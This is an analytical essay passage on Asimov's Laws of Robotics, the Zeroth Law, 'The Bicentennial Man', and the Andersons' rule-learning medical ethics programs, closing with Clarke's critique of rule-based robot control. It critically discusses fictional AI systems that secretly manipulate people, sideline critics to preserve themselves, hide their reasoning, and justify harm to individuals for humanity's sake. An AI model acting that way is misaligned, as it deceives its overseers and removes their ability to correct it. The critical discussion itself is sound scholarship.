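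Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands", also from 1947, depicts robots that take interference to an extreme. Their single directive is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men From Harm". They stop people from doing anything that could be dangerous, and also guard them from stress, unhappiness and unhealthy habits, until people have nothing left to do but sit with their hands folded.

Williamson's robots combine an unlimited duty to prevent harm with a very broad idea of what harm is. Kallner cut back the duty. Narrowing the idea of harm to exclude brief, safe exposure would not have helped, because his robots already accepted that half an hour was harmless and worried that people would stay longer. As long as a robot counts small chances of serious harm, a narrower definition will not stop it from interfering.

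Moor's article suggests a different limit of the First Law. He observes that even if a robot were perfectly competent to choose a person's next meal, she could justifiably prefer to choose it herself. The First Law takes no account of who is entitled to decide. An order to leave the technicians alone might have expressed their right to decide for themselves, but orders fall under the Second Law, so the First Law required the robots at Hyper Base to ignore it.

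### Allen's New Laws

In the 1990s Roger MacBride Allen wrote three novels set in Asimov's universe, *Caliban*, *Inferno* and *Utopia*, after Asimov had approved his outline. In them the roboticist Fredda Leving designs robots to be people's partners instead of their slaves. Like Kallner's version, her New First Law forbids harming people but has no inaction clause. Unlike Kallner, she also rewrites the other laws. The New Second Law requires cooperation instead of obedience. The New Third Law is no longer subordinate to the Second, so nobody can order a robot to destroy itself. A Fourth Law instructs the robot to do whatever it likes unless this conflicts with the other three.

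These changes remove some of the worst entries in the table. A New Law robot doesn't have to obey a murderer who orders it to stand aside. It can rescue people because they ask for help or because it wants to, as a human bystander can. But the falling weight is as much of a problem as before, because no New Law requires the robot to catch it.

The Third Law also causes a difficulty. Suppose a New Law robot sees a child in a burning house, wants to save her, and expects the rescue to destroy it. The First Law doesn't require a rescue, and a request for help can't override the Third. The robot's own wish falls under the Fourth Law, which ranks below the Third. If the laws are strictly ranked, the robot has to stay outside, even though Leving gave it the Fourth Law so that it could do as it liked.

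## The Zeroth Law: humanity ranked above each person

In "The Evitable Conflict", the machines that obey the First Law have begun to apply it to humanity as a whole instead of to each person. This happens without anyone editing the law, whereas General Kallner changed it by removing a clause. *Astounding* published the story in June 1950, and it is the last one in *I, Robot*.

In 2052, four giant positronic computers called the Machines run the world economy, one for each region. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, is worried because they seem to be making mistakes. World Steel has produced too much, a canal in Mexico is two months late, and a few thousand people at a food plant in Tientsin are out of work. An essay on Asimov and AI in Deseret News (2026) describes the Machines as "starting to glitch", which is how it looks to Byerley at first.

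He finds that several people behind the failures belong to the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful men who resent taking instructions from the Machines. He suspects them of ignoring those instructions to discredit the Machines, and plans to outlaw the Society. Susan Calvin tells him that disobedience doesn't work, because a Machine learns how far each executive departs from its instructions and allows for it. Asimov gives no figures, but if a manager always made a tenth less steel than he was told to, a Machine that needed 90 tons could ask for 100.

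Calvin thinks the failures are deliberate, and reasons as follows:

1. The Machines work for all of humanity, so for them the First Law forbids harming humanity or letting it come to harm.
2. Economic disruption harms humanity most.
3. The likeliest cause of disruption is the destruction of the Machines.
4. The Machines must therefore preserve themselves, and they do so by easing their opponents out of positions of influence.

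The first step replaces the First Law with a different law. The First Law protects "a human being", meaning each person, so it forbids a robot to harm everybody but does not permit it to harm one person for the sake of the rest. The fourth step turns self-preservation, the lowest of the three duties, into the Machines' "first care". The ordinary Nestors reasoned in a similar way when they stayed in their seats so that they could save people later.

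The harm is small. Rama Vrasayana, a member of the Society, loses his iodine plant to a competitor and takes a lesser job there. Calvin says that a Machine cannot harm anybody "more than minimally", and then only to save a greater number. She doesn't mention the workers at Tientsin, who temporarily lost their jobs and aren't described as having opposed anyone.

Calvin admits that her theory is a guess. When Byerley asked a Machine about the errors, it answered, "The matter admits of no explanation." Calvin thinks the Machine refused to explain because the truth would hurt people's pride. But a Machine with a real fault might also have no explanation to give, and it is hard to think of an error that would count against her theory. Clarke reads the errors as "artificial stupidity" that encourages people to believe that the Machines are fallible and still need humans.

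### How Daneel reached the law

Asimov didn't make this a separate law for another thirty-five years, although a translator came close. In *The Caves of Steel*, Baley remarks bitterly that a robot must not hurt a human unless it can prove the harm is for that person's "ultimate good". Jacques Brécard's 1956 French translation changed that person's good to the good of humanity in general.

*Robots and Empire* (1985) is set two centuries after Baley's cases. According to EBSCO, the robots Daneel and Giskard uncover a plot to attack Earth and race to prevent a nuclear disaster. Clarke quotes a robot in the novel that senses a catastrophe coming but can "only follow the Laws".

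Daneel and Giskard can hardly discuss changing the laws, because the thought itself brings on roblock. *Isaac Asimov thought originally* (2012), an essay on a science fiction blog, illustrates a robot's inner conflict by quoting a conversation in which Daneel wonders whether robots might modify the laws themselves. He breaks off in the middle of the word "modify", and Giskard faintly tells him to "go no further".

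Two things help Daneel past this barrier. The first is an attack on the planet Solaria. Fandom's *Robots and Empire* describes a robot overseer there who tries to kill the spaceship captain D.G. Baley. Daneel works out that somebody has given her a narrower definition of "human" that excludes D.G. Clarke considers this kind of discovery the turning point. If designers can narrow the First Law by redefining one word, it isn't absolute, and robots might be able to change it too.

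The second is something Elijah Baley said on his deathbed to Daneel. Baley feared that his death would damage Daneel's brain, so he sent him away before the end and told him that a single life is "one thread in the tapestry". He meant that Daneel could bear the loss of one man. Daneel later uses the same thought to conclude that a robot may cause such a loss, a much stronger claim that Baley's words don't support.

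Daneel's law forbids a robot to injure humanity or, through inaction, allow it to come to harm. It ranks above the First Law, so he and Giskard number it zero. A robot must now follow the First Law except where it conflicts with the new law, and the Second and Third Laws give way to both.

### What the new law does to the order

When the original three laws were strictly ranked, only harm to other people could outweigh a person's safety. The Zeroth Law adds a fourth number, *H*, for harm to humanity, which the robot compares first. It now chooses option *a* over option *b* whenever H(a) < H(b), however much worse *a* is for any particular person.

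A robot might estimate a 10% chance that an engineered virus will wipe out humanity this century. It might also calculate that killing a certain researcher, who has done nothing wrong, would lower that chance by one in a million.

| Option | Chance that humanity dies out | People the robot kills |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the researcher alone | 10% | 0 |
| Kill the researcher | 9.9999% | 1 |

Under strict ranking, the robot kills her. The First Law would matter only if the two figures in the middle column were equal, and forecasts about the whole of humanity are almost never exactly equal. Taken literally, the Zeroth Law would therefore let a robot justify almost any injury by a difference between forecasts in the sixth decimal place.

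Weighting is less extreme than strict ranking, but it may not save the researcher. Earth has 3.3 billion people in "The Evitable Conflict", so cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 3,300 lives on average, and a robot that adds up lives would kill her to do it. If the cut were one in ten billion, it would save only 0.33 lives on average, and this robot would leave her alone, while the strictly ranked one would still kill her. But if the robot also counted future people, and expected a hundred times as many of them, the same cut would save about 33 lives on average and the robot would kill her.

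On the prohibition reading, the result depends on whether a risk of extinction counts as harm. If it does, both options let humanity come to harm, so neither is permitted. If only actual harm counts, the Zeroth Law doesn't apply and the First Law protects the researcher, but the Zeroth Law also gives the robot no reason to do anything about a 10% chance of extinction.

### The attacker whom the First Law protects

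The case for the Zeroth Law starts with a gap in the First Law, which Clarke points out "does not even contemplate" a single terrorist threatening many lives. He writes that a robot interpreting the First Law strictly would protect one person even if humanity's survival were at stake, for instance because of a deadly virus. If a man is about to release the virus and the robot can stop him only by breaking his arm, a flat prohibition on harm leaves it unable to act, as it would have left Robbie when the tractor was coming. The Zeroth Law resolves this by requiring the robot to break his arm.

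Like the Zeroth Law, a First Law that takes account of the amount of harm would let a robot break a terrorist's arm to prevent billions of deaths. Clarke quotes a character in another story who says that the First Law "is not absolute" and asks about harming one person to save two others, or three, or three billion. The terrorist example is therefore a good argument against reading the First Law as a flat prohibition, but not much of one for adding a new law above it.

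What the Zeroth Law adds to the First depends on the meaning of "humanity". Clarke distinguishes between humanity as a collection of individual people and humanity as something separate from them, as people speak of the State. If humanity is the collection, a robot that counts every harm under the First Law already protects it. If humanity is something separate, it can be harmed when nobody is hurt, and benefit while billions of people are hurt. Only in this second sense can the Zeroth Law require something that counting harms to individuals wouldn't.

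A better defence of the law is that it corrects the robots' bias towards nearby danger. A robot that never leaves home to look for strangers in trouble would also neglect a slow disaster that threatened people on other continents or people not yet born. An explicit duty to humanity forces it to consider them. This is a reason to count distant people equally, but a designer could do that within the First Law without letting small forecasts override everything else.

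When Byerley protests that humanity has lost its say in its own future, Calvin replies that it never had one, because it was always at the mercy of climate, war and economic forces it did not understand. Now the Machines understand those forces. Byerley calls this horrible, and she answers, "Perhaps how wonderful!" She has a point that people had little control before, but the Machines single out their critics and take away their factories, which a drought does not do. People could also study droughts and prepare for them, whereas the Machines anticipate whatever people do and don't explain their reasons.

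### Forecasts that nobody can check

Nautilus calls the Zeroth Law "essentially a doomsday clause" because the law's utilitarianism lets robots excuse local atrocities by appealing to the greater good. The magazine's example is the 2004 film *I, Robot*, in which a central computer called VIKI decides that humanity can't be trusted with its own fate and sends robots to take control, and they kill any human who gets in their way.

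The criticism that the Zeroth Law is utilitarian is mostly right, but it understates the problem. A utilitarian adds up what happens to people, so enough harm to individuals can always outweigh a small gain. If humanity strictly ranks above each person, no amount of harm to individuals can outweigh a small gain for humanity, unless the robot also counts that harm as harm to humanity.

VIKI and the Machines both act for humanity's sake, but VIKI's robots kill people, while the Machines make people lose their jobs. The Machines are bound by the limit Calvin described, which forbids them to do anyone more than minimal harm. Philosophers call this kind of limit a side constraint, a rule that rules out certain acts however much good they would do. The 1985 law doesn't include one. Adding one would protect the innocent researcher, but a robot limited to minimal harm might also be unable to stop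 the man with the virus. A designer could try to distinguish the two cases by allowing serious harm only to people who are causing the danger.

That rule would still depend on the robot's judgment of who is dangerous. If one person in 10,000 would cause a catastrophe and a robot judged people correctly 99% of the time, then in a group of 10,000 it would probably identify the one real threat, but it would also wrongly identify about a hundred harmless people as threats. A robot in *Robots and Empire* makes a similar complaint to Daneel, saying that the First Law deals with "specific individuals and certainties" and the new law with "vague groups and probabilities". Clarke notes that Asimov is exaggerating, since harm to individuals is also a matter of probability, but he agrees that probabilities for groups are far harder to estimate.

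A cut-off for very small differences would help here too. If it were one percentage point, the two options would tie on harm to humanity, and the First Law would protect the researcher again. But the robot still makes the forecasts, and they could be off by more than one point, so someone else would have to be able to check them.

In the books, the robots work in secret. The Machines won't explain themselves. Clarke points out that a telepathic robot could use the Zeroth and First Laws to justify making people forget that they had discovered its powers, since the knowledge would upset them. Daneel sends other robots across the Galaxy to influence "a person here a person there", and in *Prelude to Foundation* (1988) he serves as the emperor's First Minister under a false name.

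The Machines keep quiet partly out of kindness, much as Herbie lied to spare people a painful truth. But people discovered Herbie's lies within days by comparing what he had told them. A government that hides its existence for thousands of years has no one to point out its mistakes.

Clarke thinks the revised laws encourage paternalism, and notes that the people in *Robots and Empire* seem like the robots' playthings. The robots adopt the Zeroth Law because they judge themselves better able than anyone else to apply it. They later decide that choosing between people is not enough and that "we must be able to shape". Clarke writes that this differs from the usual robot takeover only in that the robots would not need force.

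Nautilus also describes a proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Russell for a machine whose only objective would be to satisfy human preferences. It would start out unsure what those preferences were and learn them by watching what people do. Calvin's Machines assume that they know better, because in her opinion people know only that what they are used to is good. Russell's machine, by contrast, would have reason to keep paying attention to people who objected. But the proposal would not be safe with a robot like Giskard, who can alter minds, because he could satisfy people's preferences by changing them first.

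### Giskard's doubt

At the end of *Robots and Empire*, Giskard applies the Zeroth Law to a whole planet. Two of Earth's enemies, Amadiro and Mandamus, have a nuclear intensifier that can make Earth radioactive. Fandom's *R. Giskard Reventlov* says that Giskard stops Amadiro but lets Mandamus go ahead, because he has determined that a slow death for Earth would serve humanity by forcing people to spread through the Galaxy. TV Tropes' *Robots and Empire* says that he lets Mandamus choose a setting that takes 150 years, hoping that people will leave and settle a Galactic Empire.

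His choice depends on the second meaning of humanity. The ruin of Earth harms the people who live there and their descendants, who will lose their home, but it benefits humanity if humanity is a separate thing whose interest lies in expanding. As soon as Daneel states the law, a human roboticist raises this difficulty by asking him, "Can you point to humanity?" and whether he can see an injury to it. A robot later replies that it might detect the "hum" of all human minds together. Detecting it could show a robot that humanity exists, but not whether 150 years of rising radioactivity will do it good.

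Giskard can't tell whether he has done harm or good, and the uncertainty destroys his brain. Before he stops working, he gives Daneel his telepathic powers.

Unlike Herbie, who is caught between two known harms, Giskard collapses after he has compared his options, chosen one and acted. Strict ranking would settle the conflict at that point, because he would follow the better forecast however small its advantage. His collapse suggests that the laws still act on his brain as potentials, whose strength depends on how confident he is.

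Invented numbers can illustrate how Giskard might weigh his decision to allow the slow ruin of Earth. Let *p* be his confidence that the ruin will help humanity. The Zeroth Law then gives a strength of 100 × p for the decision and 100 × (1 − p) against it. The First Law adds 10 against it because he knows people will suffer.

| Giskard's confidence | Pull for his decision | Pull against it |
|---|---|---|
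| 90% | 90 | 20 |
| 70% | 70 | 40 |
| 55% | 55 | 55 |

At 90% confidence, Giskard can act. If he goes on thinking and his confidence drops to 55%, the opposing pulls balance and he is in Herbie's position, although nothing outside his head has changed. He can't check his judgment, because the evidence will take at least 150 years to arrive. Even then, nobody will know how humanity would have fared if he had stopped both men.

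The Zeroth Law was supposed to help when a robot could find no good answer under the First Law. It requires the robot to judge what is best for humanity, which Giskard had no way of doing. In the old conflicts between two people's interests, a robot could at least see the harms involved.

The advanced robots' rule against reconsidering a choice might have kept Giskard working, but it would also have removed his doubt, which was the only check on him because no human knew what he was doing. A robot that can sacrifice a planet based on a forecast and never doubts the decision afterwards seems more dangerous than one that breaks down.

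### "We could never decide"

Asimov (1986), in *Foundation and Earth*, returned to Daneel some twenty thousand years later, when the travellers Golan Trevize and Janov Pelorat find him living inside the Moon. Daneel tells them about the Zeroth Law, though he now credits Giskard with conceiving it. Trevize asks how a robot decides what injures humanity as a whole. "In theory," Daneel says, the law was the answer to their problems. "In practice, we could never decide." He explains that a robot can judge an injury to a person because a person is a concrete object, but humanity is an abstraction.

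Daneel has not followed the Zeroth Law as a strict ranking would require. He says that the First Law almost forbids him to use his mental powers. He could never adjust people's minds as much as he wished, because he might harm them, and he only occasionally managed to soften the wars and disasters of galactic history. He says of Earth's radioactivity that he and Giskard "failed, in a way", although Giskard had allowed it on purpose. A defender of the law could find this record reassuring, since a robot that knows how poor its forecasts are will mostly leave people alone. But the Zeroth Law did not require that restraint, which comes from Daneel's caution and the First Law.

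Pelorat suggests turning humanity into a single organism as a way out. Daneel has already tried this by founding Gaia, a planet whose inhabitants share one mind, to make humanity a concrete thing that a robot can deal with. It took him a very long time. People had to value the whole above their own individuality, and he could get them to do that only by giving their brains an equivalent of the Laws of Robotics. A mind made up of people alone was unstable, so he had to add the animals, the plants and finally the rocks. Gaia's version of the First Law protects life in general, an even wider category than humanity.

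*Isaac Asimov thought originally* describes this as people and robots transforming each other, since the people of Gaia come to value the group above themselves, just as robots value humans above themselves. It is also a drastic solution to Daneel's inability to tell what harmed humanity. He set about changing humanity into something he could measure, which removed the separate individuals the First Law was written to protect.

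The next step is Galaxia, a single mind for the whole Galaxy. Daneel could not take that step himself because the laws barred him and Gaia from risking harm to humanity. He needed a human being to decide, and Trevize chose Galaxia before setting out to look for Earth. Trevize learns only on the Moon that Daneel founded Gaia, and that Daneel influenced two women to favour Trevize on the journey there.

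## "The Bicentennial Man" and Anderson's case for weighing duties

Daneel ended up with more power over people than any of them knew. Asimov's 1976 story "The Bicentennial Man" deals with the opposite danger, the power that the laws give people over a robot. In its key scene, the ranking of the laws works exactly as written, without deadlock, and nearly destroys the hero.

Andrew Martin is a household robot with an unexpected talent for carving wood. A court grants him his freedom, but the Three Laws remain in his brain. He puts on clothes, sets out alone for the town library, gets lost and asks two young men the way. They order him to undress and then to stand on his head, and when he falls over they tell him to stay on the ground. They talk about taking him apart, and one of them thinks it would be fun to order Andrew to do it himself.

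Andrew would not hurt any human by dismantling himself, so the First Law does not favor either obeying the men's order or refusing it. The Second Law then requires him to obey, because it outranks the Third Law's protection of his own existence. He cannot fight the men off either, because he might injure them. His freedom makes things worse, since he has no owner to complain, and one of the men remarks that they are "not damaging property".

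George, whose family used to own Andrew, arrives before the men can give the order. He says that they are threatening his life and tells Andrew to move towards them, and they run away. The scene resembles Powell's trick on Mercury, but Andrew seems to have moved because George told him to, since he says afterwards that he could see nobody was attacking George. Writing Atlas' *The Bicentennial Man*, a plot summary, also describes George's commands as overriding the men's. Without George, Andrew would have had only the men's orders.

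George then campaigns for a law to protect robots. He tells an audience of news editors that anybody can order any robot to destroy itself "for any reason, or for no reason". He asks people not to give such orders unless human safety requires it, rather than asking the manufacturer to reorder the laws. The legislature eventually forbids some of these orders, but the penalties are tiny, and George's son Paul later admits that nobody can enforce the law under most conditions. The law also binds only people, so a robot that received an illegal order would still have to carry it out.

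Changing the robot is harder than it looks. A robot that put self-protection above obedience would behave like the rover in Munroe's cartoon that refuses to explore Mars. Weighing the two duties works better. With the weights from the tank example, 4 for disobedience and 1 for damage, and a damage score of 100 for total destruction, the penalty is 4 for refusing and 100 for obeying, so Andrew refuses. But he would refuse even an engineer with a good reason to scrap him, because the scores don't include an order's purpose. He might also give in to shouting, since Asimov writes that Andrew could not resist an order the men gave forcefully enough. This suggests that orders vary in strength here as they did in "Runaround".

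### If robots have moral standing

Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, used the story to argue against the Three Laws in general. In *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics*, which she presented in 2005 and published in a journal version in 2008, she argued that the laws are a bad basis for machine ethics whether or not robots matter morally. Anderson and Anderson (2011) made the case again in *The Unacceptability of Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics*.

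She also claims that Asimov rejected the laws in this story. He had told her that it began as a commission for a book marking the bicentennial of the United States, and she takes Andrew's struggle as a reminder of how African Americans had to fight for their freedom. Asimov clearly sympathises with Andrew, but "rejected" seems too strong, because George's remedy leaves the laws in the robots and Asimov kept using them in his novels for another decade. Her argument does not depend on Asimov agreeing with it.

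A being has moral standing if an ethical theory must take it into account. Philosophers have proposed several tests for this, and Anderson thinks Andrew passes most or all of them.

| Test | Proposed by | Andrew's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Can it suffer or enjoy things? | Jeremy Bentham, Peter Singer | He says he enjoys carving, and he quivers when the men threaten him |
| Is it conscious of itself? | Immanuel Kant | He asks a robot surgeon to operate on "me" |
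| Can it want what the right would protect? | Michael Tooley | He tells a judge that he wishes for freedom |
| Is it a moral agent? | Tibor Machan | He finds creative ways to follow the laws |

Late in the story, Andrew arranges for his brain to fail slowly, like a human one, so that people will accept him as human. He argues that this doesn't violate the Third Law, because losing his aspirations would be a worse death than losing his body.

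These tests are easy to apply to a character in a story, because Asimov can decide what his robot feels. Anderson admits that real robots would be much harder to judge, since a sceptic could always say they were programmed to talk as they do. In the story, Little Miss, the youngest daughter in Andrew's first family, answers this objection by saying that she doesn't know what her father feels inside either, and judges both him and Andrew by their reactions. Among people, similar reactions are good evidence of similar feelings because people also have similar bodies, but a designer could make a robot react like a person whether or not it felt anything.

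Moral standing does not by itself exempt a being from taking orders. A horse has standing on Bentham's test, and people still tell it where to go. But under the Three Laws, any order, however pointless, outweighs Andrew's existence. If he has any moral standing, destroying him needs a better reason than two men's amusement. This is a strong objection to ranking obedience above self-protection, but a weaker one to obedience in general.

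Tooley's test also has a loophole, because a manufacturer could answer part of Anderson's objection by building robots with fewer wishes. After Andrew, the company in the story stops making flexible robots and trains each one precisely for its job. If these later robots cannot want freedom, they have no right to it under the test.

### If robots have no moral standing

Anderson's other argument starts from Kant's lecture on animals. He believed that they had no moral standing but that people should treat them kindly anyway, because "he who is cruel to animals becomes hard also in his dealings with men". Applied to robots, the argument runs:

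1. Suppose that robots have no moral standing.
2. People who mistreat something that resembles a person are more likely to go on to mistreat people.
3. So people owe it to one another not to mistreat robots that resemble them.
4. The Three Laws allow people to mistreat such robots.
5. So the laws are unsatisfactory even for robots without moral standing.

The second step is a psychological claim that needs evidence. Anderson points out that after tormenting Andrew, the men insult George by calling him "pudgy". Two bullies would probably have insulted him anyway, and a scene in a story can't show that one act caused the other. The step also applies only to robots that are like people in some way, so it excludes machines such as forklifts. Anderson accepts this limit and says the argument gets stronger the more human a robot seems.

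In the fourth step, Anderson blames the laws for something people do. The Second Law doesn't require anyone to abuse a robot, and Kant concluded that people have a duty, much like the one in George's law. In Anderson's favour, George's law is nearly useless on a lonely road, whereas a robot that could refuse orders would not need a policeman.

Even if every step of the argument holds, its conclusion is modest. Kant let people make animals work for them, and Anderson concedes that people could still make robots serve, provided that they didn't mistreat them. It might be enough to add an exception to the Second Law, so that a robot would obey unless the order would damage it for no good reason. But applying that exception requires weighing the reason against the damage, and a ranked list of laws provides no way to do that.

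### Ross's duties

Anderson's alternative comes from the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who thought that people have several prima facie duties, each of which holds unless a stronger one overrides it in a particular case. He listed seven: keep promises, make up for wrongs, return favours, treat people as they deserve, do good, avoid harm and improve oneself.

The First Law ranks causing harm and failing to prevent it equally. Ross separates doing good from avoiding harm and considers the duty to avoid harm stronger, which is why he thinks it wrong to kill one person to save five. A trivial enough promise can still give way to a small good. He offers no procedure beyond intuition for deciding between conflicting duties.

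In *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006), Susan Anderson, Michael Anderson and Chris Armen, the latter two of whom work on computing, set out to fill that gap. They objected that people who rely on intuition can do whatever they like and then call the duty that supports it the most important one. They had already written a program named Jeremy, after Jeremy Bentham. For each action, it multiplied the pleasure or displeasure each person would get by its likelihood, added up the results, and picked the action with the highest total. They gave up on this approach as a complete theory because it can justify killing one person to save several.

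### Learning a principle from four cases

Their next program, MedEthEx, dealt with one medical dilemma, in which a competent adult refuses a treatment and the health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The relevant duties are preventing harm, doing good and respecting the patient's choice. A person scores each option on each duty, from −2 for seriously violating it to +2 for satisfying it as fully as possible. Trying again never scores below −1 on respect, because nobody will force the treatment on the patient.

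In their main example, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure an infection likely to kill him. He has long-standing religious beliefs that forbid medicine. Counting his recovery as a large benefit, their scales give these scores:

| Option | Preventing harm | Doing good | Respecting his choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept his refusal | −2 | −2 | +2 | −2 |
| Try again | +2 | +2 | −1 | +3 |

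The point total favours trying again, but Anderson and colleagues say the right answer is to accept his decision, because it is fully his own and concerns his own body.

Changing the weights would not fix the sum. Suppose another patient refuses a drug out of an irrational fear, and going without it will do him slight harm. His choice is not fully autonomous, so accepting it scores only +1 on respect. Trying again is now 2 points better on harm and 2 points worse on respect. The agreed answer is to try again, so harm must have a bigger weight than respect. But in the antibiotic case, trying again is 4 points better on harm and only 3 points worse on respect, so those weights would wrongly favor trying again there too. Anderson and colleagues had rejected simple weights as unable to express how the duties relate, and they were right for these scores.

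Instead, they had a program learn a rule for when one option "supersedes" another. It used inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces logical statements. The dilemma has 18 possible cases, which combine three levels of harm, three levels of benefit and two levels of autonomy. The team trained the program on four of these cases with the answers that ethicists agreed on, and used the same four with the answers reversed as examples of mistakes.

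The program arrived at the principle that a health worker should try again if the patient's refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either fail to prevent some harm or lose the patient a large benefit. This principle gave the agreed answer in the 14 cases the program had not been trained on. Under it, the worker should try again in seven of the 18 cases and accept the refusal in the other eleven.

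In the nine cases where the refusal is fully autonomous, it is always accepted, even if the patient will die. Ross treated no duty as supreme, but the program learned something close to a supreme duty from four examples. Weights could produce the same effect if a fully autonomous refusal scored, say, +20 instead of +2, which amounts to giving the patient a veto. When the refusal is not fully autonomous, the principle uses thresholds, so it is neither a strict ranking of the three duties nor a weighted sum.

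### The robot that brings the medicine

The Andersons' *Scientific American* article *Robot Be Good* describes putting a principle of this kind into a Nao, the small humanoid that Vanderelst and Winfield also used. The robot finds a patient, brings the medicine, gives a reminder to take it and can email an overseer, usually a doctor. The doctor first enters the time of the dose, the most harm that missing it could do, the most good that taking it could do, and how long each would take to develop or disappear. The robot recalculates its duties as time passes.

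As an invented example, suppose that missing a dose does severe harm (2 points) after eight hours, that the harm builds up evenly, and that the robot acts only on whole points. If the patient keeps refusing, the harm reaches 1 point after four hours and the robot emails the doctor. If the worst outcome is slight harm (1 point) after 24 hours, the robot waits the full 24. It never emails about a vitamin that does a little good if skipping it does no harm. Speedy's two pulls stayed balanced because neither changed, but this robot's duty to prevent harm grows until it outweighs the patient's refusal.

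The robot has less information than the medical advisor did, because none of the doctor's entries gives a patient's reason for refusing. Its version of the principle also has no exception for a fully autonomous choice. A health worker using MedEthEx would therefore respect the religious patient's refusal, while the robot would report it. The report is an email to a doctor, which is a small intrusion, but the patient may not think so.

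The Andersons imagined a fuller version, EthEl, which makes rounds in a care home. It leaves its charger when its batteries are full, fetches drinks, breaks off to find a nurse for someone in distress, and goes back to charge when nobody needs it. A robot with strictly ranked laws would have to answer every trivial request until its battery died. They also imagined two residents asking a robot for the television remote at once. This is a conflict between two orders under the Second Law, like Geronimo's. Their robot gives the remote to the resident who didn't get her programme the day before, because one of its duties is fairness, which the Three Laws don't mention.

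### Can weighing get stuck?

When a robot weighs its duties, they can balance. The Andersons later gave their robot six actions and seven duties, and its scores when a reminder falls due include a tie. The three actions in the table score zero on the four duties it leaves out.

| Action | Keeping commitments | Staying ready | Doing good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remind the patient | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
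| Recharge | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Look for a task | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

A robot that added these scores with equal weights could not choose. The learned principle selects the reminder, which in effect gives a commitment more weight here than readiness or a new task.

A principle that compares options in pairs can also rank them in a circle. Suppose ethicists agree that a little more safety justifies a little less privacy, but that even a large gain in safety never justifies a large loss of privacy. A camera in the hall then beats no camera, and cameras in every room beat a camera in the hall, but no camera beats cameras in every room. Each judgment is reasonable, yet a robot that kept switching to the better option would never settle on one. This can't happen with only two options, as in MedEthEx.

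Anderson admits that where ethics gives no agreed answer, an autonomous machine would either be unable to act or act arbitrarily, both of which she finds unsatisfactory. She proposes starting with machines that advise people and leave the hard cases to the user. The Andersons likewise wrote in Scientific American that machines should make no autonomous decisions where ethicists disagree. Leaving the decision to a person works when a patient is late taking a pill, but Winfield's robot A had only a few seconds to save H or H2, and both could have fallen into the hole if it had stopped to ask.

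Another reason Anderson gives for starting with an advisor is that its designers don't have to decide whether the machine itself has moral standing. To weigh an order to dismantle himself, a robot like Andrew needs a score for his own destruction, and ethicists would have to settle the question of his moral standing before they could supply one.

### Who agrees, and on what

Anderson and colleagues say their program can learn a principle only as far as experts agree. They took their answers from Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock's book on decisions for patients and from the project's own ethicist. They chose medicine partly because ethicists agree more there than elsewhere. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), who built simulated and real versions of an eldercare robot, add that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat them than on how to treat one another. That is plausible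 for reminders and remotes, but less so for a machine that has to choose which of two people to save, because disagreement about whom to save carries over to what the machine should do.

Agreement on the answers isn't enough either, because someone has to score the case first. Anderson and colleagues count a choice as less than fully autonomous if it comes from irrational fears or from values likely to change over time. A nurse who saw the antibiotic patient's religion as an irrational fear would score his autonomy +1 instead of +2, and under the principle she should then try again. Most of the moral disagreement about this patient is over that score, which the program takes as given.

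In a later interview, Anderson, Anderson and colleagues discussed the aim of building ethical machines that rely neither on "imperfect" patterns of human behaviour nor on "preloaded hierarchical laws". The program avoids a ranked list, but it still gets its answers from human judgment. The judgment of a few trained people on easy cases is probably better than most, though.

### Predicting what a learned rule will do

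A fixed order is easier to predict than a rule that a program has learned. Anyone who knows the Three Laws can work out what Andrew will do when the men speak to him, and the men do. The Andersons' method gives up less predictability than other kinds of machine learning. The learning happens while engineers are designing the robot, so the principle doesn't change afterwards, and with three duties it fits in one readable sentence. A computer can also check it for contradictions.

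The drawback is that when the designers add an example, the program's answers to cases nobody has discussed can change, because it keeps the least specific principle that fits the examples it has been given. With six actions and seven duties, people are also less likely to notice the change by reading the principle.

Others have kept the medical duties but changed the method. *METHAD*, a prototype advisor on medical ethics, uses a fuzzy cognitive map, which represents a decision as a graph of causes and effects. The links have strengths, so its designers have returned to a form of weighting. A doctor who wanted to know why it advised against a treatment would have to trace the links instead of reading one sentence.

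## Clarke and the engineers: can ranked rules control a machine?

The Andersons still wanted machines to follow rules, as long as the rules came from good examples. Clarke concluded in a two-part article in *IEEE Computer* (December 1993 and January 1994) that Asimov's stories, taken together, disprove the idea Asimov began with, and that nobody can reliably control robots by "devising and applying a set of rules".

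Clarke's evidence comes from the stories of Asimov, who needed the laws to go wrong for his plots, so the number of failures in them doesn't show how often a real list of rules would fail. But Clarke's argument doesn't depend on that number, because he looks for causes of failure that would affect any list.

### Why the rules fail

Vague wording is the most obvious cause. In Asimov's 1955 story "Risk", somebody tells a robot to pull a control bar towards itself "firmly". The robot is much stronger than a person, so it bends the bar and ruins the controls of a hyperspace experiment. The word "human" causes a more serious problem, because the First and Second Laws both depend on it. Clarke suggests that a manufacturer could define it by skin colour, height or accent, much as somebody narrowed it for the overseer robot on Solaria. The robots of *Robots and Empire* settle on all members of the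 species *Homo sapiens*. That is a fair definition, but a robot still has to decide from a camera image whether a stranger meets it.

Robots also have to use judgment, even about whether to obey. Clarke quotes a robot story that asks whether a robot must follow the orders of a child, an idiot, a criminal, or an intelligent man who doesn't understand the consequences. A robot that must obey them all is dangerous, but if it may refuse foolish orders, its obedience depends on its own opinion of what is foolish. The law then no longer quite keeps people in charge, as it was meant to.

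Robots can also cause harm because they lack information. In *The Naked Sun*, one robot adds a chemical to a glass of milk on a person's orders, and a second robot serves the milk to somebody, who dies. Neither robot knows it is causing harm. A character in the novel complains that roboticists leave the words "to its knowledge" out of the First Law, which really forbids only actions that a robot knows would injure a human. As with Speedy, no ranking of the laws could have supplied the missing fact. Clarke adds that a robot untrained in first aid might obey the First Law by moving an accident victim and break the person's spine.

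Clarke's last worry is that a later culture might value animals, or want different rules, while its robots still follow the old ones. People can replace rules that are stored in one place, but Clarke expects most of a robot's values to be implicit and scattered through its software, where nobody can easily find them. He also thinks old robots would resist destruction under the Third Law. That seems wrong for a robot that ranks the laws strictly, since an order to submit would override its self-protection, but it could happen on the planets whose robots have a strengthened Third Law.

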